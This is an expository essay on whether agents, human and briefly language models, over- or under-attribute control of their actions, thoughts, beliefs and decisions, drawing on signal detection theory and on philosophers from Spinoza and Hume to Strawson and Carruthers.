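# Do agents overestimate how much they control their own states?

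## What counts as acting, and what counts as being acted upon?

The sense of agency is the experience or judgment that one is causing and controlling an action and its effects. People sometimes claim as their own doing something they did not cause or control (over-attribution), and sometimes disown something they did cause or control (under-attribution). *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) calls these false positive and false negative errors. Whether people overestimate their control over their movements, thoughts, feelings and choices depends on how often they make each error. Since 2025, researchers have asked much the same question about language models.

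The review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (2018) describes a well-known experiment in which people over-attribute actions to themselves. Two people share a computer mouse and move a cursor over a set of pictures. One of them secretly works for the experimenter and decides where the cursor stops. The other is more likely to say that she stopped it on a picture if she has come across that picture's name beforehand. Ouija players make the opposite error. Two or more of them rest their hands on a sliding pointer, ask questions of the dead and watch the pointer spell out replies. Their own hands move it, but they don't always recognize this. For *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018) questioned forty people at a Ouija conference, and the believers among them generally reported that the pointer had moved by itself and that they had not pushed it.

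### Doings and happenings

A state or movement is active when the agent produces or governs it, and passive when something else brings it about in the agent. The two words describe a relation. In the opening example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a fire that burns a log is active with respect to the log, which is passive with respect to the fire. The entry then describes a narrower sense of acting, which applies to ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird but not to fire. Human beings also do things intentionally, such as making a phone call.

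Mylopoulos (2022), in *The Proprietary Nature of Agentive Experience*, sorts the events of an ordinary morning described by the philosopher Donald Davidson into things that happen to a man and things he does. Waking to the sound of a violin, dozing, stumbling on the rug and spilling the coffee happen to him, while getting up, shaving and pouring the coffee are things he does. The kind of movement does not determine which group an event belongs to, because a person's arm can follow the same path whether they raise it or somebody else lifts it.

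It also doesn't matter much whether the cause is inside the body. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a person who coughs, sneezes or blushes has in some minimal sense "done" these things, though she is usually passive. A spider crossing a table counts as active because it directs its own legs, presumably without deliberating. So the "something else" in the definition can be a reflex, and an agent can govern a movement without thinking about it.

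Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. Mylopoulos recounts the case of Mrs GP, whose left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth at dinner and then grabbed her brother's ice cream, to her dismay. She had anarchic hand syndrome, a condition that follows certain kinds of brain damage, and she said that the hand had a mind of its own. If "the agent" means the whole person, nervous system included, then she disowned her own action. If it means whatever carries out her intentions and can call a movement off, then the grabbing happened to her and her report was accurate. The second reading seems better, because such patients can stop the hand only indirectly, for instance by seizing it with the other. Some famous examples of under-attribution may therefore not be errors.

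### What a report can get wrong

"I did that" packs several claims together, and each can be false while the others are true.

The plainest claim is about what caused the event, and the cursor player and the Ouija player both get this wrong. A separate claim is about control, meaning whether the agent could have stopped or altered the event. Someone with hiccups knows they come from her own body but may wrongly think she can hold them back. Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, distinguishes having a capacity to act from exercising it. A woman who lets a friend lift her arm when she could have resisted has the capacity without exercising it, so she has control over the movement but doesn't produce it.

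People can also be wrong about why they acted. A diner who orders the fish is right that he ordered it and that he could have ordered something else. But he may credit the description on the menu when a remark from the waiter made the difference. If he sincerely believes the false reason he gives, psychologists call it confabulation.

Each claim needs its own test. A recording can show who moved the cursor. Finding out whether a person can stop her hiccups requires asking her to try. Finding out what drove a choice requires varying the suspected influence and seeing whether the choice changes.

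A report can also express either a feeling or a conclusion. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes the feeling of agency as a background buzz of control that accompanies voluntary action when nobody is thinking about it. The judgment of agency is an explicit attribution that also draws on beliefs and context. Suppose someone alone in a room presses a switch and something unexpected happens. The surprise weakens her feeling of agency, but she can reason that nobody else was there and conclude that she did it. Her judgment corrects the feeling in this case, but a judgment based on false beliefs can also be wrong when the feeling was right.

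Most reported error rates concern judgments, because researchers usually ask people whether they did something. Haggard remarks that "Did you do that?" is a slightly bizarre question when there is no other candidate, and that explicit judgments of agency are rare outside law courts. Experimenters therefore have to create doubt about who did what, which probably makes errors more common in their experiments than in everyday life. Yes-or-no answers also don't capture degrees of control, since people can feel more or less in control of a machine or a horse.

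People can claim control over their own movements or over events outside their bodies. A pedestrian who presses a button at a crossing controls the press, but she may be wrong to think she changed the lights. Moore notes that many such buttons have no effect because the lights run on timers. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, criticize researchers for often failing to distinguish control of bodily movements from control of external events. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, tested both. Forty people threw a virtual ball at a target twice per trial and said over which throw they had felt more control. On one of the two throws, the computer had altered what they saw of either the throwing movement or the ball's flight. On average, people's confidence was about equally informative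 about whether their answers were correct in both conditions. But people whose confidence tracked their accuracy well for movements did not reliably show the same ability for outcomes. The analysis was exploratory, so this is only tentative evidence of separate processes. Even so, a finding that people overestimate their control over external events should not count as evidence that they overestimate their control over their own movements.

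The same question arises for mental states. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* separates the sense of agency from the sense of ownership, which is the feeling that a body part, a feeling or a thought is one's own. A tune in a woman's head is hers, since nobody else hears it, but she may have done nothing to start it and may be unable to stop it. "Mine" is therefore ambiguous in this field, and from here on it means "my doing". Thoughts can't be filmed as hand movements can, so it is much harder to find out whether a person caused them.

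### Why one striking error settles little

If an experimenter only shows people movements that somebody else made, the only error the experiment can record is over-attribution, because participants have no actions of their own to disown. A clinic that studies only actions its patients performed has the reverse problem. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the problem with a memory test. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. A person with total amnesia who says yes to everything would get the same perfect score. To distinguish the two, the test has to mix new faces in with the old ones.

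To measure errors in judgments of agency, a researcher needs to know the true cause of each action and needs two rates. H is the share of a person's own actions that she claims as her own, and F is the share of actions she didn't cause that she claims as her own. F is her rate of over-attribution, and 1 − H is her rate of under-attribution.

Signal detection theory turns H and F into a measure of sensitivity, which is how well the judge separates own from foreign actions, and a measure of bias, which is her overall leaning towards "mine" or "not mine". The theory supposes that each action leaves her with some amount of evidence that it was hers, for instance how closely the movement she saw matched the one she intended. Own actions yield more of this evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. So she needs a cut-off, and she says "mine" whenever the evidence exceeds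 it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. In the same way z(0.9) is about 1.28, z(0.6) about 0.25, z(0.4) about −0.25 and z(0.1) about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell own from foreign at all, and higher values mean that she can tell them apart better. A negative c means that she leans towards "mine", and a positive c that she leans towards "not mine". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

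Now take two judges, each of whom faces 50 actions of her own and 50 foreign ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| H, rate of claiming own actions | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| F, rate of claiming foreign actions | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Own actions claimed | 45 | 30 |
| Own actions disowned | 5 | 20 |
| Foreign actions claimed | 20 | 5 |
| Total claims | 65 | 35 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |

Judges A and B have the same d′ of 1.53, which is 1.28 − (−0.25) for A and 0.25 − (−1.28) for B, and both are right 75 times in 100. They are equally good at telling their own actions from foreign ones, but although each performed 50 actions, Judge A claims 65 and Judge B claims only 35. Both make over-attributions, 20 for A and 5 for B, so individual examples of this error can't show which judge overclaims overall.

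The totals also depend on the mix of actions. If 90 actions are Judge A's own and 10 are foreign, she will claim 81 of her own and 4 of the foreign ones. That makes 85 claims for 90 actions, so she now underclaims, although her c is unchanged. Everyday life is probably closer to this mix than to the laboratory's even split, and a bias towards "mine" can do little harm when most actions are one's own.

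Real people can look much like Judge A. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, asked 48 adults to move a hidden hand in a circle while they watched a dot that either followed the hand or replayed a path from an earlier trial. The participants claimed control on 88 per cent of the trials where they had it and on 36 per cent of those where they did not. The reported averages, d′ = 1.24 and c = −0.71, differ from what the formulas give for those two mean rates (about 1.5 and −0.4), but both values of c show a bias towards claiming control.

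A replayed circle sometimes happens to match the hand's movement quite well, and people were more likely to say they controlled the dot when it did. Yon and colleagues simulated judges who responded only to this match, with no built-in preference for claiming control, and these judges still had a c of −0.22. A negative c therefore describes a pattern of answers that need not come from overestimating one's own control.

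Other experiments show that sensitivity and the decision cut-off do not always change together. Sugano (2021), in *Audiomotor Temporal Recalibration Modulates Decision Criterion of Self-Agency but Not Perceptual Sensitivity*, had people tap out rhythms on a mouse and hear each tone after a short or a longer delay, then tested whether they could tell their own tones from a computer's. Getting used to the longer delay shifted their cut-off but did not change their sensitivity. In *Involvement of the Intrinsic/Default System in Movement-Related Self Recognition*, people in a brain scanner judged whether a moving hand was their own or another person's. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.87 when they made the movement actively and −0.12, not statistically different from zero, when the movement was passive. Across the experiment, they were more inclined to answer "self" than "other".

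Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is free of bias only if the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of action, and a plain yes-or-no test cannot check this. Perfect scores are also a problem, because a person who claims all 50 of her own actions has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. One common remedy adds half a claim to the count and one action to the total, which lowers her H to 50.5/51, or about 0.99.

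### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. Later training, called post-training, gives the model its assistant character and behaviour. The network receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers separating the user's turns from the model's. Another person can therefore write words into the model's turn, called a prefill,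 and the model continues from them. An experimenter can also change the computation itself by adding to the activations a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept such as "bread", which researchers call steering or concept injection. In both cases the experimenter knows the true cause, much as Yon and colleagues knew which dots were replays, and can compare the model's reports with those it gives when nobody has interfered.

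## Why have philosophers thought a moved thing could believe it moves itself?

Philosophers have imagined cases in which the reader knows what moves an object but the object does not. If the object has a mind and wants to go where it is already going, it will believe it moves itself. Writers of the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries used such cases against René Descartes, who had held that people know they are free because they experience their freedom within themselves.

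### A stone, a weathervane and a compass needle

In 1674 the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza answered a critic's objections with the example of a stone in *Letter 62 (58) Spinoza to G. H. Schaller*. A push sets the stone moving, and it keeps moving after the push has ended. Suppose the stone could think and knew it was striving to keep moving. Aware only of this striving, it would believe it was completely free and kept moving only because it wanted to. Spinoza wrote that people are in the same position because they are conscious of their desires but ignorant of what caused them. A baby thinks it freely wants milk, and a drunk man thinks he freely chooses words he will regret when sober.

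Some thirty years later the French philosopher Pierre Bayle imagined a weathervane that could have wishes, in a passage Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz quoted at length in his *Theodicy* (1710). Just before the wind turns the vane towards some point on the horizon, it always gives the vane a wish to turn that way. Bayle argued that the vane, knowing nothing of winds, would be convinced it moved by itself to satisfy its desires. It would not feel forced either, because an outside cause can supply both a wish and pleasure in that wish.

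Leibniz gave the example of a compass needle that takes pleasure in turning north. The needle would believe that it turned independently of any other cause, because it would be unaware of the tiny movements of "magnetic matter" that Leibniz thought were responsible. He concluded that the inner sensation of independence that Descartes appealed to proves nothing, since the causes of a decision are often too slight to notice. For example, a person leaving a room puts one foot first without knowing what made them choose that foot.

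The stone and the vane make different mistakes. The stone really is striving to keep moving, and it is wrong only in thinking that nothing outside it started the process. The vane's wish has no effect. The wind produces both the wish and the turn, so they always occur together although neither causes the other.

Spinoza's drunk man can overestimate or underestimate his control over the same words. At night he insists that he means everything he says, and the next morning he may blame the drink. Spinoza thought he was mistaken at night, but someone who holds him responsible for his words would say he is mistaken in the morning.

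### How a strong desire can be passive

Spinoza also defined acting and being acted upon. In Part III of the *Ethics*, published in 1677 after his death, he called a cause adequate if we can clearly understand its effect through it alone, and partial if we can't. A person acts when something happens, inside or outside her, of which she is the adequate cause. She is acted upon when something happens in her, or follows from her nature, and she is only a partial cause of it.

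Spinoza extended the definitions to emotions, which he described as changes in the body's power to act, together with the ideas of those changes. An emotion is an activity if the person can be its adequate cause, and a passion otherwise. He called desire appetite that a person is conscious of.

These definitions do not mention how strong a desire is or how gladly a person follows it. Suppose a former smoker sees a stranger light a cigarette and badly wants one. Her craving can't be explained without the stranger's cigarette and the nicotine of earlier years, so she is only a partial cause of it. The craving is a passion, and she is also passive when she goes to the shop because of it. Someone who works through a proof she understands is more active, because each step follows from ideas she already grasps. Spinoza held that a mind is active to the extent that it has such adequate ideas, so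 activity is a matter of degree.

Spinoza's definition also makes activity much rarer than it is in ordinary speech. People normally count shaving and pouring coffee as things a man does, because he directs the movements. Spinoza counts the man as passive even then if what he does can't be understood through his own nature alone. By that standard people constantly claim to be active when they aren't, but largely because the standard is so high.

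Spinoza thought people were also wrong about their reasons. He held that they judge a thing good because they want it, not the reverse. A buyer who says he bought a coat for its merits would then have cause and effect backwards. Spinoza derived this from his theory that everything strives to persist in its being, and that theory can't show how often buyers are wrong.

Spinoza found more direct evidence in dreams. People dream that they speak by a free decision when they aren't speaking at all. He saw no reason to trust that waking decisions are free unless the mind makes two sorts of decision, one illusory and one free. Dreams do show that someone can experience deciding without performing the act. But it doesn't follow that waking decisions are illusory, just as dreaming of a staircase doesn't make the staircases people see when awake unreal.

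### Willing without perceiving any power

The thinking stone doesn't know where its wish came from. People also don't know what happens between a wish and a movement, and the Flemish philosopher Arnold Geulincx (1624–1669) concluded from this that they don't move their own bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arnold Geulincx* translates his principle as "What you do not know how to do, is not your action." A man who wants to raise his arm does not know which nerves carry the motion from his brain to the limb. Geulincx therefore held that God, not the man, moves the arm when the man wills it, a doctrine known as occasionalism. He compared the man to a baby whose cradle rocks when the baby wants it to, but only because the mother wants it to rock.

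If Geulincx was right that you don't do a thing unless you know how it is done, every claim to have moved one's own body is an over-attribution. He offered no proof because he thought the principle self-evident. Scribano, in *Quod nescis quomodo fiat, id non facis. Occasionalism against Descartes?*, traces the puzzle to the ancient physician Galen, who wondered how a small boy can say "bread" without knowing which muscles move his tongue. Galen left the question open. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, who also relied on the principle, remarked that people who know no anatomy can move their arms more skilfully than the best anatomists. His remark looks more like evidence against the principle than for it. The boy knows how to say "bread" in the sense that matters, because he can choose whether to say it.

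The Scottish philosopher David Hume started from the same ignorance and reached a more modest conclusion. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he looked for an experience that could give people the idea of power. When one billiard ball strikes another, people see one movement and then another, but nothing that ties the two together. Likewise, he argued, a person is aware of willing and then of her arm moving, but not of any force by which her will moves the arm.

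Hume argued that people do not feel the power by which they move their bodies. They know only from experience that they can move their fingers but not their liver, and they would not need experience if they could feel a power over the fingers and its absence in the liver. A man whose arm has just become paralysed often tries to move it, and he is at first as conscious of being able to as a healthy man. Hume also noted from anatomy that the will acts on muscles and nerves before it moves the limb, and people can hardly feel a power over parts they know nothing about. He said much the same about thinking. People command their ideas better than their feelings, and better in the morning than in the evening, and they learn these limits by observing themselves.

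The psychologist Daniel Wegner later drew on Hume's account to explain why people feel that they will their actions, but Hume did not deny that people move their arms. He thought common experience shows that limbs move when people will them to. He also rejected occasionalism, because nobody understands how a divine mind could move matter either. So on Hume's view, a person can be right that she raised her arm. She is mistaken only if she thinks she perceives the link between her will and her arm, when she has learned of it from experience.

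### The argument they share

These cases can be combined into one argument:

1. A thing is aware of a wish to move and of a movement that fits the wish.
2. It is unaware of what produced the wish and of how the wish is connected with the movement.
3. It credits the movement to the only likely cause it is aware of, which is its own wish.
4. It therefore believes that it moves itself.
5. It would believe this whether or not it did move itself.
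6. So the belief alone is no evidence that it moves itself.

The argument shows only that the belief that one moves oneself could be false. Spinoza called it false, but he relied on a further premise, that outside causes determine every individual thing. Bayle, more cautiously, wrote that people may be purely passive or may have active powers, and that they can't tell which by feeling. Readers know that the weathervane in his example is mistaken only because he tells them that the wind turns it.

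The claim that the belief would be the same either way is also doubtful for bodily movements. If the vane sometimes turned itself, it would claim those turns and the wind's turns at the same rate, so its sensitivity would be zero. The people who moved a hidden hand in Yon and colleagues' experiment were much more sensitive. They claimed control of the dot far more often when they had it than when they did not. Bayle's argument is harder to answer for wishes. If every wish has earlier causes, as Spinoza and Leibniz both believed, there are no uncaused wishes for comparison, so no experiment can measure whether people would notice the difference.

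Ignorance of causes can also lead people to credit themselves with too little. Bayle observed that people who study their own impulses closely often come to doubt their freedom, and that it was mainly such people who blamed the gods for their evil deeds. He cited Ovid's Medea, who struggles against her passion and says that some god opposes her. Leibniz replied with a passage from Virgil in which Nisus asks whether gods put such ardour into people or whether each person makes a god of his own fierce desire. If people do make gods of their desires, Medea disowned something that was hers. Whether ignorance leads people to credit themselves with too much or too little probably depends on how well the wish fits their other wishes, since the vane likes where it is going, whereas Medea approves of one course and follows another.

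### Leibniz's answer to Bayle

Leibniz accepted that we can't tell by feeling whether we move ourselves, but he thought metaphysics could settle the question. In his system of pre-established harmony, mind and body never influence each other. God made each of them to unfold by its own laws and to match the other at every moment. Leibniz borrowed the example of an inventor who knows every order a master will give tomorrow and builds a mechanical servant to carry out each one at the right time. The master still gives his orders freely. In this system, no other creature acts on the soul, so the soul is the real source of everything it does, and nothing moves it as the wind does in Bayle's example.

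This answer depends on the rest of Leibniz's system. It also makes the soul the source of too much, because Leibniz held that the soul produces its passions as well as its actions. Strictly speaking, then, no other creature causes anything in the soul, so nobody could wrongly claim to have produced a wish that another creature caused. (Under Geulincx's principle, by contrast, nobody ever produces a bodily movement, so nobody can wrongly disown one.) Leibniz still needed to distinguish deciding from being carried away, so he said that the soul rules where its perceptions are distinct and is in bondage where they are confused, which brings him close to Spinoza.

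### Can a caused wish be one's own?

A wish can have causes and still belong to the person who acts on it. In the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not to act as one wills. A thirsty woman who reaches for a glass doesn't know about the changes in her blood that made her thirsty. But her hand moves because she wants water, and it would have stayed still if she had preferred to wait. The stone and the vane lack this power. A stone that wished to stop would keep going, and a vane that wished to face the other way would still turn with the wind. These examples are persuasive partly because the wishes in them make no difference to the movement, whereas human wishes can make a difference even when they have causes.

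Hume stated an objection to his own view: "While we act, we are, at the same time, acted upon." If a chain of causes runs from the creation of the world to every choice, a person seems only to pass on what she has received. But Hume had also argued that people deserve praise or blame only for actions that arise from something in their character. An action without causes would have none in her character, so it would be less hers.

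His definition still credits the drunk man with too much control. The man could have kept quiet if he had wanted to, but he seems to have lost some of his control. A remark of Spinoza's suggests a stricter test. Spinoza observed that people can easily check a slight desire by recalling something else, and he thought this was why they wrongly believe themselves free. But being able to check a desire is a real form of control, whatever caused the desire. If the former smoker remembers her daughter's asthma and turns back from the shop, she controls what she does about a craving she didn't choose. She would lack that control if nothing she cares about could have turned her back.

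### Reid's defence of active power

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, defended the ordinary belief in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He agreed that nobody perceives power through the senses or in consciousness. People are conscious of exerting themselves, and they infer the power from the exertion. But he denied that they need proof before they may believe in it. Anyone who deliberates or makes a promise already assumes that the matter is in his power. This belief is as natural as trust in memory, and nobody can prove that memory is reliable without relying on it. Reid concluded that whoever calls the belief an illusion has to supply the evidence.

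Reid also admitted that he did not know how willing moves a limb. He thought that a man who knows an event depends on his will, and deliberately wills it, is its cause in the sense that matters morally. This answers Geulincx well but Bayle less well, because a thinking weathervane could say the same and still be wrong. Reid could reply that people have no evidence of a wind, which is a fair defence of the general belief that we move ourselves. But particular claims could still be wrong, just as memory is mostly reliable but often mistaken about details. Hume's paralysed man naturally believes he can move his arm, and he discovers his mistake by trying.

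## Are thoughts, beliefs and emotions things we do?

Whether someone tried is a weaker test of action for thoughts than for arm movements, because a thought she worked to produce can be exactly like one that simply occurred to her. Antonia Peacocke's *Mental Action* lists adding 67 and 78, recalling one's last birthday party and deciding to go to the park as mental actions when a person does them intentionally. Feeling a tickle in her throat and forgetting to do the dishes tend to happen without her doing anything.

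The difference is hard to explain. Boyle (2010) points out in *Mental Actions* that when someone raises her arm, she has some idea of the movement beforehand, and that idea brings the movement about. Thinking can't work this way, because someone who already has in mind exactly what she is going to think has already thought it. A thought also isn't an action just because nothing outside interferes with it. Chaining a man up doesn't limit what he can imagine, but it doesn't limit his nightmares either, and nobody would say he has those freely.

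### Waiting for thoughts to arrive

The British philosopher Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argued that people do much less of their thinking than they suppose. His main argument has four steps:

1. An event is an action only if the agent intentionally controls it.
2. A thinker can intentionally prepare for a thought, for instance by turning her mind to a problem or dragging it back when it wanders.
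3. She does not intentionally control which thought then comes to her.
4. So the preparation can be an action, but the arrival of the thought is not.

Someone who sets out to imagine a pink elephant chooses the description and then waits for the image. Strawson compared this to darts, where throwing the dart is an action but the dart entering the board is not. He thought decisions work the same way. When a woman wonders whether to take a job, the points for and against occur to her automatically, and eventually they determine her decision. Some people experience this as something they do, but Strawson called it a rational reflex. If he is right, people overestimate their control whenever they count their judgments and decisions among their actions. He did not think this made their thoughts any less their own.

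The darts example also suggests a reply. The dart's flight is not an action, but a skilled player who aims at the board and hits it does so intentionally. A thinker could produce a thought intentionally in the same sense.

In *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Seli (2017) asks what kind of control the thinker is supposed to lack. Someone who divides 288 by 12 doesn't know beforehand that she will think "24", but if she did, she wouldn't need to calculate. She also produces the answer only indirectly, by using her arithmetical abilities. Seli thinks Strawson's complaint is most defensible if it is about this lack of direct control, but he finds direct control too much to demand, since even the preparations that Strawson accepts as actions would fail that test.

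Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, argues that Strawson's reasoning would rule out bodily action too. A man who reaches for a glass doesn't choose the angle of each joint or the order in which his muscles contract. If automatic processes excluded action, his reaching wouldn't be an action. Wu thinks the mistake is to treat a whole action as either automatic or controlled. A pianist practises a left-hand passage until it is automatic so that she can play the piece as she intends.

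Wu also gives the thinker's intention a larger role than Strawson does. A student in a mathematics exam has a huge number of propositions in memory but needs only one of them, an axiom. Her intention to recall that axiom helps to select it. She doesn't control each step of the search, but she influences the result, so "waiting" seems the wrong word for what she is doing.

Strawson also appealed to his own experience, in which thinking feels like waiting for something to come to mind. Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs may have shaped this feeling. He cites an experiment by Lynn and colleagues (2014) in which people read essays against free will and then judged the time between their action and its effect. People usually perceive this interval as shorter when they act voluntarily, but the essays reduced that shortening. The experiment concerned bodily movements and measured the sense of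 agency only indirectly, so it is weak evidence about thinking. But if beliefs can weaken the feeling of agency, a philosopher who expects to be passive could produce a thought and still feel that it just came to him.

### Trying to remember

Suppose a friend asks who led Czechoslovakia when the Soviet Union invaded, and after some effort you remember that it was Dubček. Wu reports that the philosopher Christopher Peacocke counts this remembering as an action, while Strawson and the philosopher Alfred Mele do not.

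Mele nevertheless defends mental action. He distinguishes trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. When he wants to recall what he had for dinner on a certain day, Seli explains, he silently asks himself what else he did that day. Asking the question is an action, and the memory is the result he hopes for. Someone who has to think of seven animals beginning with "g" can likewise focus on the task and keep count of the names so far, even though she can't simply decide to think of "gnu".

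Peacocke counts judging, deciding and calculating as actions. In *Mental action and self-awareness* (2009), he argued that people are aware of these actions in the same distinctive way as bodily ones. A woman can know that she is raising her arm without looking at it, and on his view she knows in the same way that she is calculating. According to Boyle, Peacocke held that people gain this knowledge by taking an apparent awareness of acting at face value. Apparent awareness can mislead, as it did Hume's newly paralysed man, so Peacocke's theory explains how people can be right about their mental actions but not how often they are right.

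Brian O'Shaughnessy, another contributor to the volume that Boyle reviewed, distinguished between kinds of mental action. In his view, when someone tries to remember a name and succeeds, her trying causes the remembering, but when she talks silently to herself, willing the words and saying them are one event.

Although these philosophers use different terms, they all accept that people can try to remember and that trying can help. A woman who says "I came up with the name" is therefore right if she means that her efforts produced it. She would be overestimating her control only if she meant that she had chosen that name, because she would have had to know it already to choose it.

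### Thoughts that nobody is steering

Metzinger (2013), in *The myth of cognitive agency*, argues that most thought is not deliberate. By his test, a person has mental autonomy only if she can stop her current conscious processes and knows that she can. People whose minds are wandering usually haven't noticed, so they can't choose to stop, and dreamers rarely know that they are dreaming. Metzinger concludes that people lack mental autonomy for roughly two thirds of their conscious lives, although his own figures for an average day add up to only about half. He compares most conscious thought to breathing or a heartbeat, bodily processes that people sometimes become aware of.

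The "myth" in Metzinger's title is the belief that conscious thinking is typically rational and self-controlled. He suspects that philosophers spread it because they think hard for a living and treat the thinking they do at work as typical. He also describes a mistake that anyone might make. A woman comes out of a daydream and says, "I realized I had drifted off, and I brought my attention back." Metzinger raises the possibility that the realization just happened to her, and that her account of it as something she did is a confabulation that keeps her picture of herself coherent.

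Metzinger's test requires a person both to know what they are doing and to be able to stop it. Some daydreamers fail only because they haven't noticed that they are daydreaming, and would stop at once if they did. A person with an obsessive thought may notice it all day and still fail because they can't stop it. It seems too strong to say that the daydreamer has lost control in the same sense. Metzinger does recognize mixed cases, such as a student in a dull lecture who occasionally steers a pleasant fantasy in a better direction and then lets it run.

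Carruthers, in *Mental actions*, thinks that mind-wandering is active even when nobody guides it. He compares it to strolling around an unfamiliar city with no overall goal, where each turn into a new street is still an action. He argues that a wandering mind changes topic because the person unconsciously decides to attend to something that matters more to her. The change feels passive because she doesn't notice what prompted it, whereas on a walk she knows that she turned to look at a shop sign. People also commonly fail to count wondering and remembering as things they do. So Carruthers thinks people fail to recognize some of their thinking as action, whereas Metzinger thinks they count too much of it as action.

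Metzinger and Carruthers could agree on every fact about a daydream and still disagree about whether it was active. Carruthers counts an unconscious shift of attention as a person's decision if it serves her concerns, while Metzinger counts it as active only if she can stop it.

### Hearing oneself decide

Carruthers does think people overclaim when they describe their decisions. In Oxford University Press's *Who's in charge anyway?*, he argues roughly as follows:

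1. Conscious thoughts occur in working memory, the short-term store that holds a phone number until one can write it down.
2. Working memory contains only sensory material, such as images and the sounds of inner speech.
3. Decisions are not sensory.
4. So decisions are never conscious.

When a woman silently says to herself "I'll do it now", she takes the sentence to be her decision. On Carruthers's view, she has at most decided unconsciously, and the sentence is evidence of that decision. She interprets it as she would if somebody else had said it aloud, but so quickly that she doesn't notice. Carruthers told Scientific American that people know their judgments, intentions and goals in the same indirect way.

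He does not conclude that people lack self-control. The woman's unconscious goals and beliefs govern what she does, and he regards them as part of her. She is therefore right that she decided and wrong only in thinking she did so consciously.

In *Mental actions*, Carruthers goes further and argues that deciding is itself passive. His example is a laboratory task in which people press one key if a cloud of dots drifts left and another if it drifts right. Activity representing each answer builds up in the brain, and the decision is the instant at which one of them reaches a threshold, which nobody controls. A commenter on his article asked whether decisions in general work this way. Even if they do, people who say "I decided" often mean the whole process of deciding. Someone who spends a month choosing a house visits properties, asks for advice and compares prices, though the instant at which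 she settles on one may be passive.

In *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, Shepherd replies that Carruthers's evidence doesn't rule out conscious decisions. Much of that evidence comes from people who give false reasons for their choices. Shepherd imagines Dan, a father of two with one ice cream sandwich left. Dan pictures his daughter's delight and gives her the sandwich, then tells his son that she deserved it more. Dan is wrong about his reason, and he doesn't realize that he favours his daughter. But he may still have consciously decided to give her the sandwich.

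Carruthers also relies on an experiment by Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992), who asked people to choose which index finger to move when they heard a click from a magnetic brain stimulator. When the researchers aimed it at motor areas, people who moved within 200 milliseconds chose the finger on the opposite side from the stimulation 80 per cent of the time, and they were not aware of any influence. Slower responses showed no such bias. Shepherd points out that the stimulation therefore biased some choices but did not determine them all. The participants were unaware of an influence on their choices, but they may still have chosen consciously. Shepherd does not claim to have shown that conscious decisions occur.

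### Beliefs that answer to reasons

Few people think they can choose their beliefs. Someone offered a thousand pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain can't form the belief to get the money. So if activity requires choice, beliefs are passive. Richard Moran, Pamela Hieronymi and Matthew Boyle, who wrote the review mentioned above, deny that activity requires choice.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran started from how people answer questions about their own beliefs. A woman asked whether she believes it will rain normally considers the weather, not her own mind. She settles what she believes by reaching a conclusion about the weather. Moran contrasted this with a patient who learns of one of her beliefs from her therapist's evidence but can't find that belief convincing when she considers the matter herself. The patient knows about her belief much as she might know about somebody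 else's.

Hieronymi argues that a belief embodies a person's answer to a question about what is true, and an intention embodies her answer to the question of what to do. The person has what Hieronymi calls evaluative control over these attitudes because she can reconsider the questions. She has managerial control when she takes steps to produce an attitude that suits her purposes, much as she might act on an object in the room.

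Suppose Nora believes that her brother took money from their mother's bank account. She checks the statements and finds that a forgotten standing order accounts for the missing sum. She exercises evaluative control over her belief when she concludes that he didn't take the money, because in reaching that conclusion she gives up the belief, without any further step.

Now suppose there are no statements and Nora wants to stop suspecting her brother because it spoils her visits. Her wish is a good reason to want a different belief, but it has no bearing on whether he took the money, so she can't drop the belief just because she wants to. She can avoid the subject, or ask a friend to remind her of his kindnesses. If her suspicion fades as a result, she has exercised managerial control. She chose to change her belief, but she could only do so indirectly, and she might have failed.

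Intentions have a similar limit. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. The billionaire pays in the morning, whether or not the person later drinks the toxin. She has an excellent reason to form the intention but no reason to drink the toxin, so she will find it hard to intend to drink it. People who think they can intend whatever they like therefore overestimate their control, even over the attitudes that lead most directly to action.

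On Boyle's own account, in the essay *Active Belief* (2009), a person is active in holding a belief for as long as she takes it to be true, not only when she makes up her mind. In his review, he suggests that producing a result is only one of several ways of being active, and that philosophers have wrongly treated intentional bodily movement as the model for all of them.

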